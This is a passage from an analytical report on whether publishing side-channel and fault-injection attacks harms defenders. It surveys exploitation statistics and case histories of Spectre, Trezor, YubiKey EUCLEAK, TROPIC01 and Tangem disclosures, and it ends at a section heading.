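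Zhang accepts this for new areas but finds it less convincing in mature ones, where another attack may be worth less than a better protection. On that view, an attack's value depends on its target. Designers learn almost nothing from one more key recovered from an unprotected AES program, but an attack on a new masking scheme, or on software for a standard that companies are only beginning to adopt, can still change a design before millions of copies exist.

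A second reply is that defences already exist but don't get into products. Zhang grants that this may be the bottleneck in some areas, such as physical side channels, where protection can require new hardware. If so, more defence papers would help less than engineers with the time and budget to put existing countermeasures into the next chip.

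## Exploitation measured after attack code became public

Almost all measurements of what attackers do after a release concern ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that lets a stranger run commands on a web server. Security companies can count attacks on these flaws because the attacks cross networks where the companies have sensors. Nobody keeps comparable records of power or electromagnetic attacks on chips. The software figures show how often and how soon attackers exploit flaws with public code, but they apply only partly to side channels. They apply best to processor attacks, because those also run as software.

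### Public code as a warning sign

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps companies with thousands of unpatched software flaws decide which to fix first. It gives every flaw in the public catalogue a daily score, the estimated probability that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. The researchers combined data on 192,035 published flaws with 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation, recorded between mid-2016 and the end of 2022 by organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy computers around the world. Attackers had tried to use 12,243 of the flaws, or 6.4%, including attempts that failed or targeted machines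 without the flaw.

The model consists of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It uses 1,477 properties of a flaw, including its vendor, its age and the wording of its description. Other properties record whether anyone has published attack code in the Exploit-DB archive, on GitHub, or in Metasploit, a testing tool with ready-made attacks. When Jacobs and colleagues divided each score among the properties behind it, published attack code contributed more than any other class of property. The single property that contributed most, however, was the number of references in the flaw's catalogue entry, a rough measure of how much attention the flaw has received.

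Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that maintains the model, reports a result of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The company also improved the program that finds and sorts published attack code for the model. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model, so outsiders cannot check how much weight the new version gives to that code.

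Simpler counts show the same association. The first *Prioritization to Prediction* report, from the security research firm Cyentia Institute, found that 23% of published flaws had attack code and 2% had known attacks. Flaws with code were seven times as likely to be attacked as those without. Together these figures imply that about 6% of the flaws with public code had known attacks, compared with less than 1% of the others.

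Ready-made tools are a stronger sign of exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues found that 60.5% of the flaws with a Metasploit module were under attack in December 2022, though these made up only 14.9% of all the flaws attacked that month. Kenna Security, which sold software for managing flaws, reports in *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* that about 85% of attack volume was aimed at flaws with published code.

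None of this shows that the code caused the attacks. EPSS would predict exploitation just as well if attackers never downloaded the code, as long as researchers wrote it for flaws that attackers already preferred to target.

### When the code comes out before the fix

Timelines are better evidence of cause and effect because they show what came first. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used, comparing how attacks spread with how patching progressed at hundreds of organisations. Attackers had the advantage for about 9 of the 15 months, and for 12 of the 15 when attack code came out before the patch. In those cases, attacks also began an average of 47 days earlier.

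In *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security tested whether early attack code makes defenders patch sooner, makes them detect attacks sooner, or helps attackers start sooner. They studied flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using records of more than 6 billion instances of flaws on 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations. They found that attacks started 98 days earlier on average when code came out before the patch. Organisations patched those flaws about 10 days more slowly, and the data did not support the idea that they detected attacks sooner.

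This is the strongest evidence that a release can harm defenders, but it compares different kinds of flaws. When code appears before the patch, the vendor may have been slow to act or impossible to reach, or attackers may already have been using the flaw when somebody published a copy of their code. Such flaws would probably have harmed defenders even without public code. The comparison is also weak evidence about code released after a patch, which is the usual order in coordinated disclosure.

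In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), working at Luxembourg's national computer incident response centre, compiled dates for 3,758 exploited flaws. In their first attempt, 40% of the attack dates were actually the dates on which someone had published attack code, because a program had filed every Exploit-DB entry as an attack. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. A study with the same mistake would wrongly find that attacks begin when code is published. Even after the corrections, about two thirds of the dates were those on which a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

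A skilled attacker can also learn about a flaw by reading its fix, without waiting for a proof of concept. *PoCEvolve* examined 26,803 flaws with a patch on GitHub and found that developers had published the fix before the flaw's catalogue entry in 97.1% of cases, by a median of 18 days.

Defenders can use published code too, but they are often slow to do so. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns public attack code into rules for detecting the attack in a company's logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule.

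### Telling everyone or telling the vendor

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms to compare full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and raised the risk of a first attack. The effect was larger in periods when people reported many flaws, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

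The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that full disclosure speeds up countermeasures as well, so attackers give up and move on. They did not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

Equal numbers of attacks may not cause equal harm, though. Detectors count attempts, and an attempt in the first week is more likely to find an unpatched machine than one six months later. Firms that run intrusion detectors probably also respond faster than firms that don't. The study compared ways of announcing a flaw, and full disclosure may include working code or only a description, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of releasing code.

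### The flaws that everyone wants

The main problem with this evidence is that people write public code for the flaws attackers already want. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public code for 43.8% of code-injection flaws, which let attackers run their own commands, but for only 10.3% of flaws that let a program read past the end of a block of memory. The types with the most public code tend to be easy to exploit and to do serious damage. Researchers and criminals would independently pick many of the same flaws, because those flaws make both good demonstrations and good targets.

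EPSS does not try to solve this problem, because it can predict exploitation without identifying the cause. Comparing the same flaw before and after a release solves part of it, because the flaw's type and appeal to attackers stay the same. The first Cyentia report found that detected attacks increase five-fold when code comes out. But publicity about a flaw could prompt both the code and the attacks. Most detectors also recognise only attacks that match a signature, and a signature is much easier to write with the attack code in hand. Some of the five-fold increase may therefore be attacks that were already happening but had not been detected.

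Mitra and Ransbotham's design has a different version of the problem because finders choose how to disclose. A finder may go public immediately because the vendor ignored them or because attacks had already begun.

The best way around the problem is to find a case where the supply of code grew for reasons unrelated to attackers' interests. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies one. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. They began to disclose many more flaws in their own products. Before the launch, about 3% of their flaws had public attack code within three months of publication. That share did not change significantly afterwards, so the amount of public code also grew.

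Mosk compared 13 Glasswing organisations with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have the model. The number of Glasswing flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds, in proportion to disclosures, but the number that attackers used stayed at about 6.5 a month. Judging by their EPSS scores, the additional flaws appeared as dangerous as the earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws available, in which case more public code does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

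This design handles the confounder better than the others, but its results are imprecise. They rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise or fall, and they cover only the first three months after each flaw was published. The firms are also among the best-defended software companies in the world, and their repairs did not slow as disclosures rose, so a maker of cheap cameras might fare worse.

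Like the other studies, Mosk did not vary the release of code separately from the disclosure of the flaw. A conference or archive could remove this confounder by publishing accepted attack code after randomly chosen delays.

### How quickly attacks now follow

Google's threat analysts found that the mean time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Other measurements produce very different results.

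| Measure | Flaws covered | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean from patch to first attack (Help Net Security) | 2018 | 63 |
| Mean from patch to first attack (Help Net Security) | 2024 | −1 |
| Mean from patch to first attack (Google Cloud) | 2025, estimated | −7 |
| Median from publication to first evidence of attack (Mosk) | Glasswing organisations, January 2024 to March 2026 | 0 |
| Median from publication to first evidence of attack (Mosk) | Thousands of smaller and other vendors, same period | 17 |
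| Median from disclosure to first evidence of attack (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy) | Flaws of any age attacked after disclosure | 298 |

A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a year can make the mean time from patch to attack negative, even when most attacks come after the patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report the two groups separately. Their figure of 298 days is probably too long because it includes old flaws and many late catalogue listings. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) gives a fuller picture. Detectors recorded the first attempt before publication for 8% of 13,807 exploited flaws, within a month for 40%, and within a year for 70%.

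Attacks that begin before a flaw is public cannot be the result of published code. Among the exploited flaws in Glasswing organisations' products, 57% were already under attack when the vendor published them. Publication can still change who attacks and how much. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used secretly for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A few careful attackers had found the flaws themselves, and many others then began using them.

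AI ought to make all of this faster. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate from before capable AI that a person took about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, while AI agents in tests now do it in minutes. But records of real attacks do not yet show how much time AI has saved attackers. Most of the fall in Google's figure had happened by 2024. Mosk reports that no model could solve expert-level hacking exercises in UK AI Security Institute tests until 2025 at the earliest, so AI-written exploits can hardly explain the decline up to then.

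They might explain more of what has happened since, but Mosk found only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period that attackers first used within 90 days after disclosure, too few to estimate whether the delay had shrunk. A program that turns a patch into an attack also can't help with attacks that start before the patch. It matters most in the weeks after the patch, when owners are still installing it and an embargo on code is meant to protect them.

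### Spectre samples in a malware repository

The best-documented suspected use of a side channel by real attackers involves the processor attack Spectre. Researchers published Spectre and the related Meltdown attack in January 2018, after an embargo, along with some simple proof-of-concept code. Security companies soon noticed a surge of files using the two flaws on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* recounts some fear that criminals were experimenting. AV-TEST, Fortinet and Minerva Labs examined the samples, and investigators classified them as harmless variations of the researchers' public code and found no evidence of attacks.

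In *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021), the French researcher Julien Voisin reported that somebody had uploaded a working Spectre exploit for Linux to VirusTotal the month before, along with one for Windows. Unlike the 2018 samples, the Linux exploit was a finished tool, and it could read a protected file that holds details of users' accounts.

Later reporting supported the quotation marks around "wild" in Voisin's title. SecurityWeek reported that the files came from CANVAS, a commercial network-testing product with hundreds of exploits. Its maker was Immunity, the company of Dave Aitel, who had debated disclosure with Swire in 2004. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit in an attack, and noted that a professional tester might have uploaded it.

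The case complicates the arguments both for and against open release. The simple code published in 2018 led to many copies, but investigators found no resulting attacks. Immunity supplied the finished exploit only to paying customers, which delayed its spread but did not prevent it. TechBeacon's *Spectre returns to haunt us* quoted a report that copies were circulating in chat channels run by security researchers, and a prediction that they would soon reach GitHub.

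Many computers were still vulnerable at the time. SecurityWeek attributed this partly to the fixes, which slow machines down, and partly to the relatively low risk of an attack. Sample code for the flaw was public, but there was still no sign that criminals were using it.

### Too much trouble, or too hard to see?

One explanation for the rarity of side-channel attacks is that criminals have easier options. Of the exploitation attempts Cyentia recorded over several years, 38% targeted flaws more than ten years old, so old attacks are evidently still worthwhile. Murphy and Stone argue that there are more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers to break into them. Someone who can trick an employee into revealing a password has little reason to extract it from a processor's cache. Physical attacks are even less attractive because the attacker must first obtain each device.

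The balance changes when one device protects a very valuable secret or one that many devices share. Pirates have been willing to spend up to $10 million on breaking a set-top box chip, so some criminals will pay for a hard attack if they can sell the result many times.

The other explanation is that side-channel attacks go unnoticed. Jacobs and colleagues say that their sensors favour attacks that arrive over a network and are poorly suited to detecting those that run on the victim's own machine or require physical proximity. For example, they would not expect to find evidence that thieves had exploited a flaw in the remote keyless entry of certain cars, however often it happened. EPSS also scores only flaws in the public catalogue, which omits many physical leaks. A low or missing score is therefore weak evidence that a side-channel flaw is safe.

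*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* reports that standard logging tools record activity from only about 60% of public proofs of concept, in a sample that excludes hardware flaws. A thief who measures a stolen card on a bench leaves nothing in a company's logs. If the thief then uses the extracted key, the bank sees a valid transaction, and an investigator may blame a stolen PIN or a dishonest customer.

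For software attacks on processors, the first explanation fits better. The attacker has to run a program on the victim's computer, and antivirus companies can find that program's file. They searched for Spectre samples and traced the ones they found to public demonstrations and a testing product. A careful spy agency could avoid leaving such a file, so the evidence against widespread criminal use is much stronger than the evidence against a few targeted operations.

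For physical attacks, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that exploitation is rare, because nobody has sensors where they could detect it. Large-scale theft would still show up indirectly, through unexplained fraud, cloned cards or missing money, even if victims never learned the method. But a single extraction from a valuable target might never be discovered, so a published model could help such an attacker without affecting the statistics that researchers collect.

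## Hardware wallets and security keys: details withheld and details published

No sensors record physical attacks, so most of what is known about them comes from case reports. The most detailed reports concern two portable devices. A hardware wallet stores the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency and uses them to sign payments. A security key proves its owner's identity to websites. A thief can take either device away to attack it, and some of these devices cannot be updated.

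The people who broke them used both side channels and fault injection, and they made different decisions about what to publish.

| Device, year of publication | Kind of attack | Fix for devices already sold | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Nano S, 2018 | Neither: a flaw in how one chip checks another | Software update | Full account, with slightly weakened code |
| Trezor One (PIN), 2019 | Side channel | Software update | The method, after the update |
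| Trezor One and Model T (master secret), 2019 | Fault injection, by Kraken's account | None | Cost and speed, without the technique |
| Trezor One and Model T (master secret), 2020 | Fault injection | None | Detailed steps |
| YubiKey 5 (EUCLEAK), 2024 | Side channel | None | Detailed technical report |
| TROPIC01 chip, 2026 | Fault injection with a laser | Partial | One flaw in detail, another held back until 2027 |
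| Tangem card, 2026 | Fault injection with a laser | None | Detailed account, without the spot on the chip to aim at |

### Trezor: one flaw with a patch, another without

SatoshiLabs, a Czech company, makes the Trezor wallets. The two models discussed here ran open-source software on an ordinary microcontroller, while Ledger, a competitor, builds its wallets around a secure element. In late 2018, Ledger's Donjon team told SatoshiLabs about five weaknesses in the two Trezor models.

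One was a profiling attack on the PIN. The Donjon recorded 200,000 traces on a Trezor it had modified, trained a simple classifier for each digit, and then used the classifiers to guess the unknown PIN of another Trezor. The device wipes itself after 16 wrong guesses. According to Ledger Donjon's *Breaking Trezor One with Side Channel Attacks* (2019), ten guesses were always enough, and a refined version needed 5.5 on average. The team used a $20,000 oscilloscope but thought a $1,000 model would be enough.

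SatoshiLabs issued new firmware on 6 March 2019. Five days later, after two extensions of the embargo, Ledger summarised all five weaknesses in *Our Shared Security* (2019), but it did not describe the PIN attack in full until June. By then SatoshiLabs had paid a bounty, and the classifiers would have been of little use against an updated wallet. They would still have worked on a wallet stolen before its owner installed the update. (Ledger's two posts give different dates for its report of the PIN flaw, 31 October and 20 November 2018.)

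The Donjon also found a way to extract the *seed*, the master secret from which a wallet derives all its keys, and no update could prevent it. At first, the attack took an expert a full day with more than $100,000 of equipment, and people dismissed it as too specialised to matter. The team then rebuilt it around a circuit board that cost about $100. Ledger Donjon's *Unfixable Seed Extraction on Trezor* (2019) reports that the new version took five minutes and worked on all of the roughly 20 devices tested. On the smartcard industry's scale of attack potential, the cheaper equipment alone would lower the attack's score by about four points.

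Ledger published these results on 1 July 2019 but kept the technique secret, and said it would be irresponsible to release the board's design or to sell it. Owners could protect themselves with a *passphrase*, an extra secret the wallet doesn't store. The Donjon recommended about 37 random characters, which is probably more than most people will tolerate.

The details stayed secret for seven months. On 30 October 2019 the security team at Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, told SatoshiLabs about a similar attack. It published detailed steps on 31 January 2020, the date given in The Daily Hodl's *Popular Cryptocurrency Wallet Gets Cracked in 15 Minutes* (2020). Kraken had spent several hundred dollars on equipment and estimated that it, or criminals, could mass-produce a simple attack device for about $75. It called the Donjon's attack a variant of its own, and said it was publishing so that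 owners could protect themselves before a fix arrived.

SatoshiLabs's chief technology officer praised Kraken's conduct as responsible disclosure, but no fix was coming for existing wallets. Kraken's security chief told The Block (*Kraken Security Labs*) that SatoshiLabs would essentially have to make a new device. Trezor replied that the attack couldn't be carried out remotely, that a passphrase defeated it, and that, according to its research, physical access was a threat to 6–9% of people.

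An embargo could not help here, because there was no fix to distribute. Owners had known since July 2019 that they needed a passphrase, so they learned little from Kraken's details. The details were more useful to people who built other products on the same family of chips, since Ledger's post had not revealed enough for them to judge whether their products were affected. The next day, Li (2020), in *First Public Demonstration of STM32 Flash Readout Attack by Voltage Glitching*, warned users of an open-source security token to choose stronger PINs.

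Some attackers had probably known for years how to read protected chips. Li recalled that several Chinese companies were offering this service in 2018, and guessed that such services had existed since about 2012 to help firms copy competitors' products. Nobody had confirmed that the services worked. In January 2018 engineers were discussing published weaknesses on the chip maker's forum, under the title *readout protection cracked on STM32* (2018). Counterfeiters with money and contacts would therefore probably have had the attack without further publication. Kraken's steps would have made more difference to a capable hobbyist with a stolen wallet and no such contacts.

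### Two recoveries and a redesign

The published accounts document no theft that used any of these Trezor attacks. They do document people opening wallets with the owner's consent.

In 2018 Dan Reich and a friend put $50,000 into the cryptocurrency Theta, and they later lost the PIN to the Trezor One that held it. Reich (2022) describes in *I had $2 million dollars in crypto locked on a wallet* how they found Joe Grand, an engineer in Portland, who practised on wallets of the same make and model. Grand (2025) recalls in *How I hacked a hardware crypto wallet and recovered $2 million* that he expected an easy job because the research was already public. It took more than three months, and he had only one chance with the real device.

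Kraken's publication may have had nothing to do with Grand's recovery of the crypto. BeInCrypto's *Hardware Hacker Rescues $2M in Crypto From Trezor Wallet* links the job to a flaw that a 15-year-old found in 2017, which Trezor says it has fixed in newer devices. Grand's experience suggests that published research can be far from a finished tool, since even a professional hardware hacker needed months. But a thief with many stolen wallets could risk more mistakes than he could.

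The other case fits Kraken's publication better. CoinDesk (2023) gave a Trezor T to Unciphered, a company that recovers locked cryptocurrency, and Unciphered extracted the seed and the PIN. Trezor said it had too few details to respond fully, but that the attack looked like a type it had discussed publicly in early 2020. Unciphered could have used Kraken's steps, older research or its own research.

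These recoveries are also a benefit of published attacks that the theories of disclosure leave out. Someone who has forgotten their PIN gains from an unfixable flaw, at least while they still have the wallet.

Trezor has since added secure elements, which Ledger had recommended in March 2019, to its newer Safe models. Cointelegraph reported in *Hardware wallet Ledger helps competitor Trezor resolve security vulnerability* in March 2025 that these chips effectively stop inexpensive hardware attacks. That month the Donjon described how attackers could still tamper with the new models before they reach the customer. Trezor answered that the Donjon had reused a known attack and that funds were safe, according to crypto.news' *Trezor Safe devices still vulnerable to physical supply chain attacks, Ledger says*.

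Supporters of publication would predict the redesign, but Trezor had other reasons for it. Its main competitor was already advertising secure elements, and Kraken says that Trezor had known about the weakness since it designed the wallets.

### EUCLEAK: 14 years inside certified chips

About 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the two highest levels of attack resistance, missed EUCLEAK. The leak came from one step of the digital signature calculation, because the time it took varied slightly with a secret number.

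Thomas Roche of NinjaLab could not study the Infineon chip directly on a YubiKey, because a security key never lets its user see or choose the private keys. He bought a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, loaded his own keys and learned how the chip behaved. Anybody could order this card, which is an example of what ENISA calls a sibling product. Roche (2024) put the cost of the equipment at about €10,000 in *EUCLEAK*. He recorded the YubiKey with an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but he was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough.

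He measured the smartcard with Scaffold, a test board that Ledger's team documents publicly, and loaded his programs onto the card with an open-source project. Equipment and software that researchers had shared for general use helped him find a flaw that had gone undetected for 14 years under the confidential system.

An attacker needs a few minutes with the YubiKey and has to cut open its plastic case, then close it convincingly to return it unnoticed. The attacker has to repeat the measurements for each website's key. If the owner also logs in with a password, the attacker needs that too.

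Roche contacted Infineon, Yubico, the smartcard's maker and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's cryptographic software with its own, and released firmware 5.7 on 6 May. But YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so only new keys benefited. Yubico says it has sold more than 22 million keys of all kinds, according to SC Media's *YubiKey 5 devices open to cloning via side-channel attacks*.

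Infineon reported a working patch on 26 July and offered Roche a patched chip to test. He declined because he could not verify the change without the source code, and he left that check to the certification laboratories. The patch had not yet gone through certification when he published on 3 September. He wrote that in the vast majority of cases, chips already in use can't receive it.

Roche released a long technical report, which NinjaLab's project page offers for download without listing any code or traces. NCC Group's partial replication suggests that the report was enough for a skilled team to reproduce much of the attack. Roche advised owners to keep using their keys, because phishing is a far bigger danger than cloning.

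Nobody could repair the keys, but publication let websites and companies reduce the risk. Each login advances a counter in the security key, and a website that checks the counter can detect a clone when its count conflicts with the original's. Roche estimated that this check would limit a clone to a single use once the owner had the real key back. Companies can also choose a different signature method or require a PIN, and none of these measures depends on the attack code.

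Two security professionals explained to SC Media why the risk is hard to judge. Callie Guenther of Critical Start expected only governments, insiders or advanced criminals to use EUCLEAK, but noted that intelligence teams typically do not look for such attacks. Jason Soroko of Sectigo most feared attacks that somebody could automate for less skilled people. This is a good reason to publish the report but hold back a polished tool.

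### An open chip and a closed card

In 2026 Ledger's Donjon team broke two more products with laser fault injection, in which a precisely timed laser flash on the bare chip makes it skip or corrupt a step. Fault injection and side-channel attacks often go together, and here the team used side-channel recordings to work out when to fire the laser.

TROPIC01 is a secure element whose maker, the Prague company Tropic Square, publishes most of its design. Tropic Square supplied samples to Ledger Donjon for an audit that began on 23 December 2025. The Donjon read the published code, guessed where a check might be weak, and had a working attack 34 days after the audit began. It could run its own software on the chip, but after another month of attempts it could not reach the chip's protected store of secrets. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* dates the Donjon's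 report to Tropic Square to 27 January 2026.

Tropic Square's engineers then found a way into the store, and told the Donjon that it existed but not how it worked. The Donjon looked again and found a way in too. On 3 June both companies published the first attack in detail. According to its *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026), Tropic Square is withholding details of the second until spring 2027 to reduce misuse, and expects to be delivering redesigned chips by then. It estimated the cost of the laboratory equipment at more than €30,000 and knew of no real-world exploitation. The Donjon will withhold its details until the same date.

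In the same announcement, Tropic Square's chief executive argued that hiding flaws only creates a false sense of security. The company still withheld the details of one flaw, while admitting that it existed. This is a reasonable compromise because customers learn that the secrets on the chip could be exposed and can plan for it, while a thief learns much less.

The temporary fix was weaker than the announcement suggests. Tropic Square advised customers to disable the mode in which the chip accepts new software, but the Donjon had reported on 6 May that it could get around this protection in under an hour.

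TROPIC01 is one of three layers of protection in the Trezor Safe 7. Tropic Square informed Trezor of the vulnerability within days, according to Trezor's *TROPIC01 chip vulnerability disclosure*. Trezor (2026) told owners that the chip does not hold the keys to their coins, and that breaking it alone reveals neither the PIN nor the backup. Trezor cannot fix the chip remotely, but the wallet's design limits the damage if the chip is broken.

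Tangem sells a wallet shaped like a bank card, built on a closed Samsung chip with a high-level security certificate. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes using a laser to make the card accept a new password without the old one, which gives the attacker control of the funds. The weak check was in Tangem's own software, which the chip's certificate did not cover. Tangem cards cannot receive updates, so every card in circulation remains vulnerable. Ledger reported the flaw on 10 February 2026 and later published most of the method in an undated post.

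Ledger withheld the exact place on the chip to aim the laser. The Donjon, its security team, found that place through extensive work with a laboratory worth about $250,000, and could then break another card in about two hours. The location is the part of the attack that transfers most easily. Like trained weights, it would spare anyone else that work, though they would still need the laser.

Tangem's head of communications, Nilov, replied the same day in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*. He wrote that the report "omits key details", that the practical risk to everyday users was virtually non-existent, and that he knew of no real-world loss from a laser attack on any hardware wallet.

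Nilov also defended the design. A wallet can wipe its keys at the first sign of tampering if the owner has a written backup, but most Tangem customers choose not to have one, so a false alarm could lock them out of their money for good.

The cost of an attack explains Ledger's decisions better than whether a fix exists. Neither the old Trezor wallets nor the Tangem cards could be repaired. Ledger withheld the whole technique when the attack cost $100, but only one detail when it cost $250,000. The $100 attack would have been available to far more people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

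### A bounty that required silence

Companies often pay researchers for reporting flaws, and the terms can determine what the public learns. In November 2017 Saleem Rashid found that an attacker could replace the software on one of the two chips in Ledger's Nano S without the secure element detecting the change. A dishonest reseller could use this to choose the owner's seed in advance. Ledger first judged the attack implausible. Three days after his report, Rashid demonstrated it and sent Ledger his source code.

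Ledger released an update on 6 March 2018, and Rashid published two weeks later. He had turned down the bounty because Ledger's agreement would have barred him from publishing his technical report. He had also begun to worry that customers would not get a proper explanation, because Ledger's chief executive had played down the flaw on Reddit in comments Rashid considered inaccurate.

Rashid released proof-of-concept code but deliberately made it a little less reliable. This hinders people who copy the code without fixing it and still lets others verify the flaw, though a skilled programmer could probably repair it. Ledger's newer model, the Blue, had no update yet when the code came out.

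Withholding the details hadn't kept the flaw secret. Several other researchers worked it out from Ledger's instructions for installing the update and then contacted Rashid. He thought Ledger had combined the drawbacks of two policies, because it drew attackers' attention to the fix without telling customers that it was urgent.

Some bounties allow publication. On 2 June 2019 SatoshiLabs paid Ledger for the PIN attack, and Ledger described the attack in detail 15 days later. Under terms like those Rashid refused, a researcher has to choose between the bounty and publishing. Researchers who accept such terms leave no public record, so the known cases over-represent people who preferred to publish.

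### Competitors who look for each other's flaws

Much of this research comes from companies that sell rival products. Ledger says that keeping the industry secure is a shared responsibility. Ledger Donjon's *Extracting seeds from Wallets* (2019) describes the team's study of five wallets, including HTC's Exodus, which had a remotely exploitable flaw. HTC fixed everything the team found in the Exodus and, by Ledger's account, set up a bounty programme as a result.

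Other companies do the same. In spring 2020, the maker of the BitBox wallet reported a remote ransom attack on two competitors, Trezor and KeepKey. Trezor paid a bounty and fixed the flaw that September, but KeepKey's owner did not fix it until November 2021 (BitBox, *A ransom attack on Trezor's and KeepKey's passphrase handling*). NinjaLab demonstrated a side-channel attack on the Ledger Nano S and withheld the details while it talked to those affected. Ledger patched the flaw in January 2019.

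Competing wallet makers have the skill, the equipment and a motive to find flaws in each other's products that an independent researcher may lack. That motive can also affect how they present the results. Crowdfund Insider's *Trezor Responds to Questions regarding Cryptocurrency Wallet Vulnerabilities, Defends Against Ledger’s Claims* shows Trezor answering Ledger's 2019 findings with a reminder of a flaw in Ledger's own wallets. A company gets most of the publicity from announcing that a rival's product is broken. Releasing a tool that strangers can use adds little publicity, and the company could share the blame for any thefts. Commercial rivalry may therefore lead to many announcements but relatively few ready-made attacks.

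### Why the cases cannot settle the question

In four of the cases (the Nano S, Kraken's attack, EUCLEAK and the first TROPIC01 flaw), the public learned the details 93 to 137 days after the vendor did. None of these delays left time to replace hardware, and only Tropic Square tied part of its timetable to the arrival of new chips.

The Trezor attack comes closest to a natural experiment, because one team withheld the details and another then published them. No theft using it is documented before or after publication, but a theft that nobody traced to the attack would go unrecorded here too. When coins are taken from a stolen wallet, the public record of the transfer doesn't show whether the thief used Kraken's steps or found the seed written down nearby. Nilov's statement that laser attacks have caused no known losses has the same limitation.

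The benefits are equally hard to attribute. Yubico was already changing its software when Roche contacted it, and Tropic Square planned its new chips after a private report. Both vendors began this work before anything was public, so publication can at most have sped it up. Publication did more for people outside the vendors, such as operators of websites that can check a counter.

Wallet makers could gather better evidence with little effort. When customers report a stolen device, a maker could ask whether the funds later moved, and record the model and whether the owner had set a passphrase. If, after an attack became public, losses rose on the affected models but not on others, that would be the first direct measurement of harm from publishing a physical attack.

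## Processors and online services: attacks released alongside fixes

Nobody could repair an old Trezor wallet or a YubiKey already sold. Flaws in processors and online services are usually easier to fix. A processor maker can change some of a chip's behaviour by updating its *microcode*, a layer of instructions inside the processor, and operating systems can avoid the operations that leak. A website can change its own servers. University teams find many of these flaws and often publish their code with the paper. A fix usually exists by then, but it may take months to reach the machines that need it.

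### Spectre and Meltdown: a secret that the repair gave away

Meltdown and Spectre both exploit work that a processor begins in advance and then discards, which can leave traces of data in its cache. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre made another program leak its own data, and affected Intel, AMD and Arm chips.

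Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the three chip makers on 1 June 2017. Academic groups in Graz and elsewhere then found them independently, which suggests that a capable attacker could have done the same. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but this time the companies agreed on a publication date of 9 January 2018.

Large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon had time to prepare, while many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were briefed only in late December. Intel did not tell the US government before the news broke, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Intel's customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, had known earlier. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses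 to software flaws, also learned late, and its first public advice was to replace the processor.

A serious flaw in Intel's processors was disclosed six days earlier than planned. Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them rushing through an unusual change to the kernel. In late December an AMD engineer proposed an edit to that change and explained why AMD's chips did not need it. The Register reported the flaw on 2 January. The next day Erik Bosman, a researcher in Amsterdam, announced that he had reproduced it, and the researchers who had found it published their papers within hours. Bosman had no attack code from them, so withholding the code did little to delay a specialist who could read the fix.

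The Spectre paper included a short example program, and the Graz team released demonstrations of Meltdown within about a week. Criminals did not visibly profit, and the samples that soon appeared on VirusTotal were harmless copies. The hurried fixes did more visible damage that month. Microsoft suspended an update that left some AMD computers unable to start, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing its first microcode update because some machines rebooted unexpectedly. More testers might have caught these faults before publication, but involving them would also have made an earlier leak more likely.

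### Four disclosures in 2026

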